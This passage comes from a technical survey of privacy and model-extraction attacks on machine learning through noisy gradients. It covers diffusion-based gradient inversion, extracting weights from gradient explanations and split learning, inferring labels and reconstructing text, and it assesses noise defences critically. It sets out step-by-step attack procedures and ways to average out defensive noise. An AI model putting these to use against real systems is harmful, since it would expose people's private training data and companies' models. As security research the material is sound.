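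The attacker builds a substitute network whose gradients have the same shape as the client's, and computes clean gradients on unrelated images. The attacker then rearranges these gradients into squares and trains the diffusion model on them. If the attacker knows the noise scale M, they multiply the stolen gradient by 1/√(1 + M²) and start the reverse process at the step with the matching noise level. An ordinary gradient inversion attack then reconstructs the client's image from the cleaned gradient.

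The table compares PSNR in decibels with GRNN, an earlier attack that generates images with a neural network. A smaller ε means more noise.

| Private images | GRNN, ε = 1 | Mjölnir, ε = 1 | GRNN, ε = 10 | Mjölnir, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 14.7 | 17.9 | 20.2 | 33.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| STL10 (larger photographs) | 12.2 | 12.4 | 21.0 | 19.8 |

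Liu and colleagues report that Mjölnir improves on earlier attacks by about 209% on average, but much of that comes from comparing it with weak attacks. The 2019 attack scored below 0.3 decibels at ε = 1 on all three datasets. Mjölnir clearly outperformed GRNN only on the digits. The diffusion model was trained on gradients from small greyscale pictures of clothes, which probably resemble gradients from digits more than those from colour photographs. A version also trained on noisy gradients did somewhat better on all three datasets. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method has difficulty with transformers, the networks behind modern language models, because they are more complex and have more parameters.

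Carletti and colleagues also clean the reconstructed image, but they train the cleaning model on the errors of the specific attack. The attacker runs the attack on public images similar to the client's, then trains a diffusion model to turn the reconstructions into the originals. One experiment used about 106,000 pairs of reconstructions and originals. With no defence in place, this method raised the PSNR of the Cocktail Party Attack's reconstructions from 12.4 to 14.8 decibels on batches of 256 photographs.

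It helped much less against noise. With batches of eight images, the results were:

| σ | Attack alone (PSNR) | With cleaning (PSNR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 12.1 | 13.3 |
| 0.001 | 10.95 | 10.37 |
| 0.01 | 10.94 | 10.38 |

Carletti and colleagues explain that the cleaner can't restore an image if the original attack has recovered nothing recognisable. The scores support this because they are almost identical at 0.001 and 0.01, so the gradient was probably contributing nothing at either level. For comparison, a plain grey picture scores 10.8 decibels if the true pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The failure also makes sense because the Cocktail Party Attack has to separate the examples within the gradient before it can reconstruct any of them.

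### Guiding a diffusion model with the gradient

A cleaner that works on a finished reconstruction cannot go back to the gradient to check its changes. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, combine the two operations. Taking logarithms and derivatives in Bayes' rule gives

∇ log p(x | g̃) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(g̃ | x).

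The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, the direction that makes the image more plausible. Comparing gradients supplies the other, the direction that makes the image fit the evidence better. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Start from an image of pure random noise.
2. Use the diffusion model to predict the clean image behind it.
3. Compute the gradient that this predicted image would produce in the client's network, and its distance from the noisy gradient.
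4. Take one denoising step, mixing the usual random part of the step with a push that reduces the distance.
5. Return to step 2 until the reverse process is complete.

Step 3 is an approximation. Early on, many clean images could have produced the noisy one, and the attack uses the gradient of their average rather than considering each of them. Meng and colleagues derive bounds on the resulting error and interpret them as showing that more noise makes reconstruction harder. Their lower bound falls as σ rises towards 1, so it does not support this claim for the noise they tested, and the experiments are better evidence for it.

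The main experiments used 256×256 portraits from CelebA, one image per gradient, and a small convolutional network. Without noise, the attack reached 41.1 decibels, compared with 29.4 for the best competitor, an earlier diffusion attack by some of the same researchers. With noise, the scores were:

| Noise variance | σ | PSNR, Gaussian noise | PSNR, Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
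| 10⁻³ | 0.032 | 24.1 | 24.2 |
| 10⁻² | 0.1 | 15.0 | 15.2 |
| 10⁻¹ | 0.32 | 9.0 | 8.6 |

At a variance of 10⁻², the best competitor was GGL, which searches among the images that a generator network can produce. It scored 13.9, compared with 11.3 for the attack by Geiping and colleagues and 6.6 for the 2019 attack. At a variance of 10⁻¹, the reconstructions were probably no closer to the originals, pixel by pixel, than a plain grey picture.

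However, these scores are for the best image produced at any point during the attack. With a noisy gradient, the PSNR rises at first, as the diffusion model fills in a smooth and roughly correct picture, then falls as the attack starts to fit the noise. An attacker without the original can't tell when the peak occurs. The comparison with competitors at 10⁻² also uses this peak score, so the lead of 1.1 decibels may not hold in practice. An attacker could estimate a good stopping point by practising on public images with the same amount of noise, but Meng and colleagues do not test this.

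Better tuning might also improve the attack. Meng and colleagues gave the push towards the gradient a weight of 0.2, which worked best of the values they tried on clean gradients. Bayes' rule suggests reducing this weight as the noise grows, which should delay or prevent the later decline. They also used Euclidean distance for Laplace noise, although the sum of absolute differences would suit it better. So the similar results for the two distributions don't show that Laplace noise protects as well as Gaussian noise of the same variance.

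The diffusion model was trained only on photographs of faces, but the attack also worked on other subjects when the gradients had no noise. On ImageNet, it scored between 25 and 30 decibels for five of the six networks tested. Meng and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs no prior knowledge of the private data. That is reasonable for clean gradients, which can determine the image almost by themselves. But the tests with noise used only portraits, for which a model trained on faces is an excellent prior. How well the attack would work on noisy gradients from other kinds of images, such as medical scans, is still unknown.

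The choice of network mattered at least as much as the noise. Even without noise, the attack scored only 10.8 decibels on portraits with a ResNet-18. Meng and colleagues propose predicting such differences from how strongly the parameter gradient responds to changes in the image. This measure is essentially the size of the matrix J from the Fisher information. It was 0.17 for the ResNet and between 8.7 and 52.7 for the other five networks. Among those five, higher values were only weakly associated with better reconstructions, although Meng and colleagues describe the relationship as consistent. On portraits, the attack scored 45.1 decibels with the network whose value was 8.7 and 43.4 with the one whose value was 52.7.

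Larger batches also made the attack much less effective. Without noise, the score fell from 41.1 decibels for one image to 24.5 for two, 17.5 for four and 12.1 for eight. Mixing eight images weakened the attack more than adding noise with a variance of 10⁻² to the gradient of a single image.

### Recovered and invented detail

A good prior produces a convincing image whether or not the gradient contains much information. Suppose pixels have an average value of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the gradient alone suggests that one pixel is 0.9. If that estimate also has a standard error of 0.25, the best combined estimate is 0.7, halfway between the average and the gradient's estimate. If the standard error is 1, the combined estimate is about 0.52, which comes almost entirely from the prior.

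Reporting these averages would give an attacker a blurry picture, whose blur would indicate that the details are uncertain. Image generators instead pick one sharp picture from the many that fit. The sharp picture looks more trustworthy, but choosing it at random according to its probability doubles the mean squared error compared with the blurry average, a loss of 3 decibels.

In a variant of their attack, for example, Yue and colleagues searched the output of BigGAN, an image generator, for a picture of the right class that resembled their reconstruction. They used a separate network to tag the contents of each picture, and measured the overlap as the number of shared tags divided by the number of tags that either picture had.

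| Image | PSNR, reconstruction | PSNR, generated | Tag overlap, reconstruction | Tag overlap, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 22.1 | 14.9 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Mailbox | 21.3 | 14.5 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Robin | 20.8 | 15.3 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Butterfly | 21.3 | 13.9 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

The generated pictures were much less accurate pixel by pixel but matched the contents of the originals better. An unrelated picture of the same class scored about 7.7 decibels and 0.25 on tag overlap, so the match did not come from the class alone. For the dog picture, the search started with a dog running on grass in daylight and ended with one of the same breed facing the camera in the dark, as in the original.

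The generator extracted nothing new from the gradient. Its only inputs were the earlier reconstruction and the class, so any detail it got right was either already in those inputs or correct by chance. Fine details such as the individual hairs on the dog were made up. The generator can still harm privacy, because it makes the information in the reconstruction easier for people and tagging software to recognise.

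This becomes a problem with faces. Yue and colleagues found that their generated pictures of people did not reveal who they were. Carletti and colleagues, whose cleaner had learned from other people's faces, suggest that some of their reconstructions might be good enough for recognition. Their evidence is a score of how similar the pictures look to a human viewer, not a test of whether anyone could identify the person. This matters because a generator trained on faces can turn a vague reconstruction into a clear portrait of the wrong person, or of someone who doesn't exist.

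An attacker can check a doubtful detail by computing the gradient with and without it. If the two gradients are a distance D apart and the two versions are equally plausible beforehand, the best test picks the right one with probability Φ(D/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. For the single neuron with σ = 1, suppose the attacker knows the target output and must choose between the true input, (2, −1, 3), and (2, −1, 2). Their gradients are 5.3 apart, so the attacker would be right more than 99% of the time. But the input (2.3, −1.1, 3) gives the same output as the true one and a gradient only 0.63 away, so the attacker would be right only 62% of the time, and any preference between the two would come mainly from the prior.

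For a whole image, it is easier to run the attack several times from different random starting points. The gradient does not determine details that change between runs, but those that stay the same may be either real or details that the prior always supplies, such as two eyes in a face. Repeating the attack with a gradient of pure noise helps identify details supplied by the prior. Even then, an unusual detail can disappear from every run. For example, where noise hides a tumour, a prior learned from healthy lungs could fill in healthy tissue in every reconstruction.

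## What noisy gradients reveal about the model

In ordinary federated learning, the server and all the clients already have the model's weights. Noisy gradients can reveal a model only to someone who lacks part of it. That may be a customer who receives input gradients as explanations, a customer who receives only predictions and has to estimate the gradients, or a client in split learning, where each client runs the first layers of a network and the server keeps the rest private.

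Attackers who want a model's weights have an advantage over those who want private training data. A finished model's weights stay the same from one query to the next, so each noisy gradient gives more evidence about them, whereas a client's batch may be used only once.

### How clean gradients expose the weights

One gradient reveals the weights of a linear model, and a classifier that turns a weighted sum into a probability p is almost as easy to copy. Its gradient is p(1 − p) times the weights, and the service also returns p, so the customer can divide the gradient by p(1 − p) to get the weights. Milli and colleagues reconstructed such a classifier of handwritten digits with one query, compared with 784 queries using predictions alone, one for each pixel.

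A network with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons is piecewise linear. Each neuron switches on or off at a flat boundary that divides the input space in two. The gradient is constant within a region where no neuron switches, but it differs between regions.

Suppose a network has two hidden neurons. The first is the neuron from the earlier examples, with weights (1, 3, 2) and bias −1, and the second has weights (2, −1, 1) and no bias. The output is twice the first neuron's value minus the second's. At the input (0.5, 0, 0) only the second neuron is on, so the gradient is (−2, 1, −1). At (2, 0, 0) both are on and the gradient is (0, 7, 3). Subtracting the first gradient from the second cancels the second neuron's contribution and leaves (2, 6, 4), which is the first neuron's weight vector multiplied by its output weight, 2. The gradient changes at (1, 0, 0), where the first neuron's weighted sum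 plus its bias must be zero, so the bias is −1.

Milli and colleagues turned this into an algorithm for networks without biases:

1. Choose a random straight line through the space of inputs. It crosses each neuron's boundary once.
2. Take a segment of the line whose ends have different gradients, and keep halving it until it is too short to contain two boundaries.
3. Subtract the gradient at one end from the gradient at the other. This gives one neuron's scaled weights, up to sign.
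4. Search the rest of the line for the next boundary, until all h neurons are found.
5. Use 2h ordinary predictions to settle the signs.

The last step is needed because (2, 6, 4) could come from a neuron with weights (1, 3, 2) switching on or from one with weights (−1, −3, −2) switching off.

For a network with d inputs and h hidden neurons, the attack takes about h log h queries in total. The log h factor arises because more neurons put the boundaries closer together on the line, so each search needs more halvings. The network has dh + h weights. A prediction supplies one number and a gradient supplies d, so gradients reduce the number of queries by a factor of about d. With 784 inputs and 100 neurons, an attacker needs at least 78,500 predictions but might need only about 100 gradients. The theorem assumes exact gradients, a single hidden layer and linearly independent weight vectors,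 the last of which rules out networks with more hidden neurons than inputs.

For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the predictions and the gradients, without using the boundaries. For a convolutional network that classifies MNIST digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 prediction queries. The same design trained on CIFAR-10 took 100 gradient queries or 10,000 prediction queries. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Gradients helped even more when the attacker had no suitable images and sent random noise as inputs. Ten gradient queries produced a digit classifier with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 prediction queries produced one with 71%.

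Gradients also help attackers who generate their own inputs, as Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021) showed in *MEGEX*. The attacker trains a second network to generate inputs on which the copy and the original disagree. Training this generator requires the original's input gradient, which earlier attacks estimated from extra predictions. With 20 million queries, the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 92.3% accuracy using the gradients and 80.6% without them. Most services would notice that many queries. Zero-mean noise would probably slow the attack rather than stop it, because the attack uses the gradients only to choose its next queries.

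### Averaging across a boundary

*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 attacks that use explanations, 13 of which extract models. It lists no test of random noise on raw input gradients as a defence against extraction, so the figures below come from the square-root rule, not from experiments.

Suppose the service adds fresh noise of scale σ to every gradient. The attacker has found a neuron's boundary and sends n queries on each side of it. The difference between the two averages then has an error of

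σ√(2/n)

on each weight. With σ = 0.1, an error of 0.01 takes 200 queries per side. The attacker would then know the vector (2, 6, 4) to about two decimal places.

Finding the boundary also gets harder. The published algorithm checks whether two gradients differ at all, and with noise they always do. The attacker has to average several queries at each point and check whether the difference is longer than noise alone would produce. A digit classifier might have 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons whose scaled weight vectors have length 1. With σ = 0.1 and 10 queries per point, noise alone makes the squared length of the difference about 1.57, give or take 0.08. Crossing one boundary adds 1, so the attacker will rarely miss it. If each search takes 30 halvings, finding all 100 boundaries takes about 30,000 queries, compared with 3,000 for clean gradients.

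An attacker can measure the weights with far fewer than 400 queries per neuron. Once they know the weights roughly, they can work out which neurons are on at any input. Each gradient is then the sum of a known subset of the same 100 vectors, plus noise. Fitting all the vectors at once by least squares gives an error of about 2σ/√(N − h) from N queries, provided the neurons switch on and off more or less independently. About 500 queries would reduce the error to 0.01 for all 100 neurons, compared with 40,000 if the attacker measured them one at a time.

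At first, the noise hurts the attacker more than the ordinary user. If about 50 neurons are on and their vectors are roughly at right angles, a typical entry of the explanation is about 0.25, well above the noise of 0.1, while a typical entry of one neuron's share is only 0.036. But the attacker can send more queries, and the user usually looks at one explanation. Raising σ to 1 would increase the search to about 3 million queries, but it would also make the noise four times as large as a typical entry of the explanation.

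Fixing the noise for each query doesn't help here, because the attacker can query several points in a region, and they all share the same gradient. A service could instead fix the noise for each region by computing it from the list of neurons that are on. The attacker could then cross the same neuron's boundary between other pairs of regions. In a network with one hidden layer, the change in the gradient is the same at every crossing apart from its sign.

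To average over crossings, the attacker must know which ones belong to the same neuron. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack on a defence that interferes with this step by changing how similar the neurons' weights are. The attack gets past the defence by grouping the observations better and collecting more crossings when a neuron's weights are still incomplete. Noise and similar weights might work better together than either does alone, since two neurons whose vectors differ by less than the noise are hard to separate, but this is a conjecture.

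### Where averaging breaks down

The argument depends on the attacker being able to query both sides of one boundary without crossing another. In a network with many thousands of neurons, the regions between boundaries may be too small for this. A service that accepts only images with 256 brightness levels per pixel makes it harder still, because the attacker can't change a pixel by less than one level. If the noise is fixed for each query, a small region may also contain too few permitted inputs to average out the noise.

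Depth is a bigger obstacle. When a neuron in a later layer switches, the input gradient changes by the neuron's weight vector multiplied by the weights of the layers before it, scaled by an amount that depends on the layers after it. The change therefore varies from region to region, and the attacker has to work out the earlier layers first. Any errors in estimating those layers carry over into the estimates of later ones.

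*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error in a neuron's estimated weights. Its method finds the weights by collecting directions that must be perpendicular to the weight vector. If the errors in those directions and in the earlier layers add up to ε, the sine of the angle between the estimated and true weight vectors is at most 2ε/δ, where δ measures how well the collected directions determine the weight vector. When many of the directions nearly coincide, δ is small, and a little noise can turn the estimate far from the true vector.

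Even without added noise, recovering the later layers is difficult. In the largest artificial network that Biswas and colleagues attacked, they recovered no neurons in the deepest hidden layer when it used ReLU. With Leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of a negative value instead of zero, they recovered 51 to 57. The attacker had a lot of help in this experiment, including the true weights of the earlier layers. Milli and colleagues left open whether gradients are enough to reconstruct a network with two hidden layers, but *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extraction a three-Layer ReLU Network* (2021) proves that predictions alone are enough if the outputs are exact and the first layer has fewer neurons than there are inputs.

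The simplest obstacle is a limit on queries. Noise and query limits reinforce each other, because doubling σ quadruples the number of queries needed to average out the noise. In the example above, a limit of 5,000 gradients per customer would not stop the attack on clean gradients, which needs about 3,000, but it would stop the attack on noisy gradients unless the attacker could open more accounts.

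### Extraction from estimated gradients

A company that adds noise only to its explanations leaves the predictions exact. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) describes an attack that recovers a network with one hidden layer from predictions alone. The attack finds the same boundaries as Milli and colleagues' algorithm, but it assumes that the model computes its outputs to about 16 significant digits, so it is sensitive to any noise on the predictions.

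A different attack shows how an attacker can adapt to noise. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) extracts a type of layer used in language models. The layer's neurons switch on gradually and have no sharp boundaries, so the attack compares outputs at nearby inputs instead. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.0001 to each output lowered the score for recovering the neurons' directions to 0.33. When the attacker moved the inputs in steps of 0.30 instead of 0.01, the score rose to 0.91. Rounding the outputs to four decimal places gave almost the same results. The experiment tested only one target.

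For image classifiers, the main difficulty is the number of pixels. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, so estimating its gradient one value at a time takes about 150,000 queries. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample*, reduced this to about 137 with their SuperPixel method:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
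2. Change one colour channel of one superpixel slightly, and record how much the model's output changes. Repeat this for every superpixel and channel.
3. In each channel, discard every positive value smaller than half the largest one, and do the same for the negative values. Rescale the rest.
4. Train a copy whose own gradients, averaged over the same superpixels, match the values that remain.

Zhao and colleagues used 20,000 images to copy a bird species classifier that was 77.1% accurate. Their copy reached 61.2%, compared with 56.4% for the best competing method. The attack did much worse without step 3. It also did badly when they divided the image into a plain grid regardless of its contents.

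Zhao and colleagues report 271,000 queries for the 20,000 images, or about 14 per image, which doesn't match the figure of 137 per image. If 137 is right, the total is about 2.7 million, and the method used more queries than its competitors rather than fewer.

Step 3 removes variation that comes from the network's own erratic gradients, not from a defender. Zhao and colleagues also tested three defences that alter the returned predictions to mislead people who train copies. These lowered the copy's accuracy to between 52% and 59%, but also lowered the original's to between 71% and 74%.

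The method suggests a way to clean noisy explanations with a single query. If a service adds independent noise to the gradient of every pixel, averaging over a superpixel of 900 pixels reduces the noise thirtyfold. But the gradients of neighbouring pixels often have opposite signs, and averaging then removes much of the signal as well. The signal remains in patches where the pixels mostly agree, and these are probably also the patches that an ordinary user would notice in a saliency map. A company therefore can't easily hide them from an attacker while showing them to users.

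### Extraction in split learning

In split learning, a client runs its data through the first layers and sends the resulting activations and the correct labels to the server. The server finishes the computation and returns the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations. The client needs this gradient to train its own layers, so even a server that refuses to return predictions can't withhold the gradient without ending the training.

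Withholding predictions achieves little if the server keeps only one layer. Suppose that layer has a weight vector W_k for each class k, and gives class k the probability p_k. For the usual classification loss, the gradient returned for label c is

Σ p_k W_k − W_c.

If the client sends the same activations again with label c′, only the last term changes, so the difference between the two answers is W_c − W_c′. Ten queries therefore reveal all the differences between the weight vectors of ten classes, and the predictions depend on the weights only through these differences. If the server added noise, the client could repeat the queries and average the answers, as before.

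Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, attacked servers that kept more layers. The network, a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, had 91.9% accuracy. In the first attack, the client trains a copy of the server's layers to return the same gradients as the real ones. In the second, the client starts with random inputs and uses the gradients to adjust them until the server's loss for a chosen label is small. It then trains the copy on these inputs and their labels. The table gives the accuracy of the copies; guessing would score 10%.

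| Layers on the server | Matching gradients, server almost fixed | Matching gradients, server still training | Crafted inputs, server almost fixed | Crafted inputs, server still training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.0% | 53.1% | 91.6% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 12.1% | 83.5% | 35.6% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 10.9% | 35.5% | 15.3% |

Both attacks worked well on small servers that were hardly changing, as when a client joins to fine-tune a finished model. They did much worse when the server was still learning, because the same query then gets a different gradient each time. Gradient matching was affected most. Random noise would not necessarily be as effective, because averaging old answers with new ones removes zero-mean noise but not the error caused by a server drifting steadily in one direction as it trains. Li and colleagues tested a penalty on large weights in the client's layers as a defence.

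Some attacks would work no matter how much noise was added to the gradients. A client with 1,000 of the original training images could ignore the gradients, keep its own layers and train replacements for the server's. With five layers on the server, this copy reached 90.8%. Putting more layers on the server makes extraction harder, but it also keeps the client's activations closer to its raw data, which makes the data easier for the server to reconstruct.

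### Tests of noise on explanations

Researchers have also tested noise on other kinds of explanation, where it mostly failed as a defence. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023), an earlier paper by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, attacks simple models such as decision trees through LIME, a method that explains a decision by approximating the model near one input. LIME shows which features mattered and the thresholds around the input's values. The attacker changes the important features just enough to cross those thresholds, asks the model to classify the new inputs, and trains a copy on the answers.

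Adding new Laplace noise to the thresholds for each query made the copies better. The shifted thresholds led the attacker to try more varied inputs, and the model still classified all of them correctly. Using the same noise for every query also failed, and made the copies very slightly better. Stronger noise could have prevented the extraction, but the explanations became useless first because their thresholds were mathematically impossible. The researchers also expected noise to fail for SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each feature.

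This experiment is better evidence about that attack than about gradients. The attacker used the explanations only to decide where to look, and learned the model from exact labels. An attacker who reads weights off a gradient depends on the explanation's numbers, so noise in them would hinder that attacker more.

Oksuz and colleagues' survey reports a similar failure for image classifiers. Yan and colleagues trained copies to match both predictions and explanations, then perturbed the explanations as a defence, using the signs of a gradient rather than random noise. The copies' accuracy changed by 0.49 percentage points on house numbers and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also describes perturbed explanations as insufficient against extraction without training data, and adds that large noise makes explanations less useful.

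Some services explain a refusal by showing the smallest change that would have led to acceptance, which reveals a point close to the model's decision boundary. According to the survey, adding calibrated noise to the generation of these examples removed most of the advantage they gave an attacker trying to extract the model, and the examples kept some of their usefulness. But Oksuz and colleagues point out that most tests use an attacker who does not adapt. A real attacker could combine repeated noisy explanations or derive new ones from the model's predictions.

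### What the noise hides first

The square-root rule also shows which weights an attacker can recover most easily. To get the sign of a weight w right about 98% of the time, the attacker needs an error of w/2, which takes 8σ²/w² queries on each side of the boundary. Finding the sign of a weight ten times smaller takes 100 times as many queries. Finding the value of w to within 1% takes 2,500 times as many as finding its sign. Noise therefore hides small weights and exact values first, while the attacker can still recover the signs of the largest weights, which belong to the features that matter most to the model.

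A neuron's overall direction is somewhere in between in how hard it is to recover, and the difficulty grows with the number of inputs. Suppose the neuron's scaled weight vector has length 1 and σ = 0.1. Estimating its direction with a cosine of 0.9 to the true one takes about 67 queries per side for a 784-pixel digit, but about 12,800 for a photograph with 150,528 values. Noise therefore hides this direction better in models with large inputs, unless the attacker can average over neighbouring pixels or fit all the neurons together.

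The attacker may never need the absolute size of a neuron's weights. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every prediction unchanged, because the incoming and outgoing scales affect predictions only through their product.

A good copy does not need accurate weights either. When Biswas and colleagues stopped using the true weights to work out the neurons' signs, they got more of the signs wrong, but after further training the copies still agreed with the originals on nearly all predictions. On inputs they had not used for training, agreement was between 98.9% and 99.9% for their two smallest networks, but only 56% and 58% for two CIFAR-10 classifiers.

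## What noisy gradients reveal about the training data

A noisy gradient can reveal a patient's diagnosis without revealing the scan. An attacker needs much less signal to identify the diagnosis, since there are only a few possible diagnoses but a vast number of possible scans.

Suppose M candidates would all produce gradients of the same length, ‖g‖, in unrelated directions. Noise alone gives the best of the wrong candidates a reading of about σ√(2 ln M), so the right one stands out while σ is below roughly

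‖g‖ / √(2 ln M).

The table applies this to a gradient of length 1. It assumes the attacker knows everything else about the example and can test every candidate. The text rows use the 50,257 tokens (words or fragments of words) in the vocabulary of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

| What the attacker wants to know | Candidates | Highest workable σ |
|---|---|---|
| The label, out of 10 classes | 10 | 0.47 |
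| The label, out of 1,000 classes | 1,000 | 0.27 |
| One token of a text | 50,257 | 0.21 |
| A whole text of 20 tokens | 50,257²⁰ | 0.05 |
| Every pixel of a 32×32 colour image | 256³⁰⁷² | 0.005 |

Whether the client trained on a particular record is a yes-or-no question, and attackers can answer it under more noise than any of these. The last two rows are theoretical, because nobody can test that many candidates. Attackers have to search for the text or image instead, and noise often makes the search fail long before it removes the information.

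### Labels

The last layer of a classifier adds a bias to each class's score. For one example and the usual classification loss, the gradient for these biases is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the true class's entry. If an untrained network assigns equal probability to ten classes, the entry for the true class is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 and the other nine are 0.1. An attacker can identify the true class by finding the negative entry, and attacks have used this rule since 2020.

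Noise with σ = 0.1 hardly hides the label, because the true label's entry is still ten standard deviations below the others. With σ = 1, an attacker who picks the lowest entry is right about 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing at random.

However, the label also leaks through the last layer's weights. The weight gradient for each class is its bias gradient multiplied by the features the network extracted from the example. Features that have passed through ReLU are never negative, so the attacker can add up the entries of each class's weight gradient without them cancelling out. With 512 features that average 0.5, the total is about −230 for the true class and 26 for every other class. Noise with σ = 1, which largely hid the label in the biases, changes each total by only about 23, so the true class is still obvious.

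Labels are harder to recover from a batch's gradient. In a batch of 16, each image lowers the bias-gradient entry for its class by 1/16. If the network still assigns all ten classes equal probability, the entry is 0.1 for a class with no images, 0.04 for a class with one and −0.025 for a class with two, so looking for negative entries misses any class that occurs once. Huang and colleagues point out that the early methods also can't count how many images share a label. Du and colleagues list later attacks that can, but counting requires more precision than finding a single label, and noise with σ = 0.1 would obscure the counts in the bias gradient.

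Wang, Hugh and Li add in *More than Enough is Too Much* that a real client's data often fall into just a few classes, which makes the labels harder to estimate. This concentration does make the exact counts harder to estimate, but it also makes the main class easier to identify. If all 16 images belong to one class, its entry is −0.9 again. The main class may be all the attacker wants, since a label can itself be sensitive. Du and colleagues give the example of a user's purchase history.

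### Labels in split learning

In some forms of split learning, only the labels must be kept secret. For example, a website may know what its visitors looked at, while a shop knows which of them bought something. The website is the client and the shop is the server. The shop supplies the labels itself and returns only the gradient for the activations.

For a yes-or-no label, this gradient is (p − y)v, where p is the predicted probability, y is 1 for buyers and 0 for everyone else, and v measures how the score changes with the activations. If 5% of visitors buy and the untrained network predicts 5% for everyone, the gradient is −0.95v for buyers and 0.05v for the others. The buyers' gradients are 19 times longer and point the opposite way. The website can sort visitors by the length of the gradient or, if it already knows one buyer, by the angle to that buyer's gradient. The vector v is the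 same for every visitor if the shop has only one layer, but it varies with more layers, which makes both tests less reliable.

Suppose v has length 1 and the shop adds noise with standard deviation 1 to the gradient of each of 128 activations. The two groups are one standard deviation apart along v, so if buyers and non-buyers were equally likely, the website could tell them apart about 69% of the time. Adding noise only along v would give the same protection against this test with 1/128 of the total variance.

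Marvell, a defence from 2021, works on this principle. It uses different noise for the two labels, adds extra noise along the line between their average gradients, and chooses the amounts that make the labels hardest to tell apart for a given total variance. This probably helps training less than the variance suggests, because training needs that direction too. The website can also average out the noise, because a visitor's label stays the same between passes through the data. Averaging 25 passes with fresh noise would raise the 69% to about 99%, as long as the predictions had hardly changed.

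### Words from the space a gradient spans

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the embeddings of a text's tokens, and suppose a layer of a language model multiplies X by a weight matrix W to get Y. The gradient for W is

Xᵀ · ∂L/∂Y.

Every column of this matrix is a weighted sum of the embeddings in the text, so the columns lie in the space that those embeddings span, and usually span all of it. If the text is a single token with the embedding (2, −1, 3), every column is a multiple of that embedding, so the columns all lie on one line through the origin. The attacker can search the vocabulary for tokens whose embeddings lie on that line. A token with the embedding (0, 4, 1) is 4.1 away from it, so the attacker rules it out.

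GPT-2's embeddings have 768 dimensions, and a text of 20 tokens spans at most 20 of them. An unrelated embedding would have about 99% of its length outside that space, so the test separates right tokens from wrong ones very sharply. DAGER, an attack that Petrov and colleagues published in 2024, uses the test to find the tokens and then checks combinations of them against later layers, which can recover whole batches of text exactly. When a batch contains nearly as many tokens as the embeddings have dimensions, the gradient spans almost all the dimensions and nearly every token passes the test.

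Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, replaced this pass-or-fail test with scores. Their attack has three stages:

1. Score every token by how close it is to the spaces spanned by the gradients of the first layer's attention heads, which are parts of the layer that work in parallel. Keep the best 960 to 3,200 tokens, depending on the batch size.
2. Build candidate sentences from these tokens, preferring those that fit the second layer's gradient and read fluently.
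3. Compute the gradient that each candidate sentence would produce. Choose the one that best matches the client's gradient, subtract its contribution, and repeat until there are as many sentences as examples in the batch.

The last stage applies a matched filter repeatedly. Li and Li measured the results with ROUGE-1, which scores how many words a reconstruction shares with the original, up to 100 for a perfect match. On batches of eight film reviews and a 6-billion-parameter model, their attack scored 88 and DAGER scored 69.

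They then added Gaussian noise to the gradient of one short review on GPT-2. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words.

| σ | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 78.1 | 72.8 |
| 0.00005 | 55.9 | 34.5 |
| 0.0001 | 26.7 | 16.6 |
| 0.0005 | 9.6 | 1.9 |

Without added noise, the attack scored above 93 on the same dataset even when the client took many training steps. At σ = 0.00005, the attacker still recovers more than half the words but only a third of the word pairs, so the noise hides word order before it hides the words themselves. Some of the final score of 9.6 may be due to chance, since unrelated English sentences share words like "the".

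### Why exact methods fail early

An exact test fails on noisy gradients because random noise gives the gradient full rank, so every token in the vocabulary passes. If the attacker keeps only the largest singular components, the test misses tokens that contribute mainly to components below the detection threshold.

Errors also accumulate. If a test keeps each correct token 95% of the time, it keeps all 20 tokens of a text only 36% of the time, and later stages can't recover a token that the first stage rejected. Li and Li name this as a weakness of their attack on noisy gradients.

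But even when the search fails, the gradient may still contain information about the text. At σ = 0.0005, a matched filter would confirm a correctly guessed sentence at six standard deviations if the norm of the sentence's gradient were above 0.003, and the norm for a single example is usually much larger. An attacker who can guess the wording, for instance because the text is a standard form with a few blanks, could skip the stages that fail.

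The words are even easier to find if the client also trains the embedding table and sends its gradient. In a classifier built on GPT-2, each token has its own row of 768 numbers in that gradient, and without noise only the rows for tokens in the text differ from zero. With noise, the squared length of any other row is about 768σ², with a standard deviation of 39σ². A token in the text therefore stands out from the rest of the vocabulary if its row was longer than about 15σ before the noise was added. This method finds the tokens without a search, but it doesn't reveal their order.

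### Images from a malicious server

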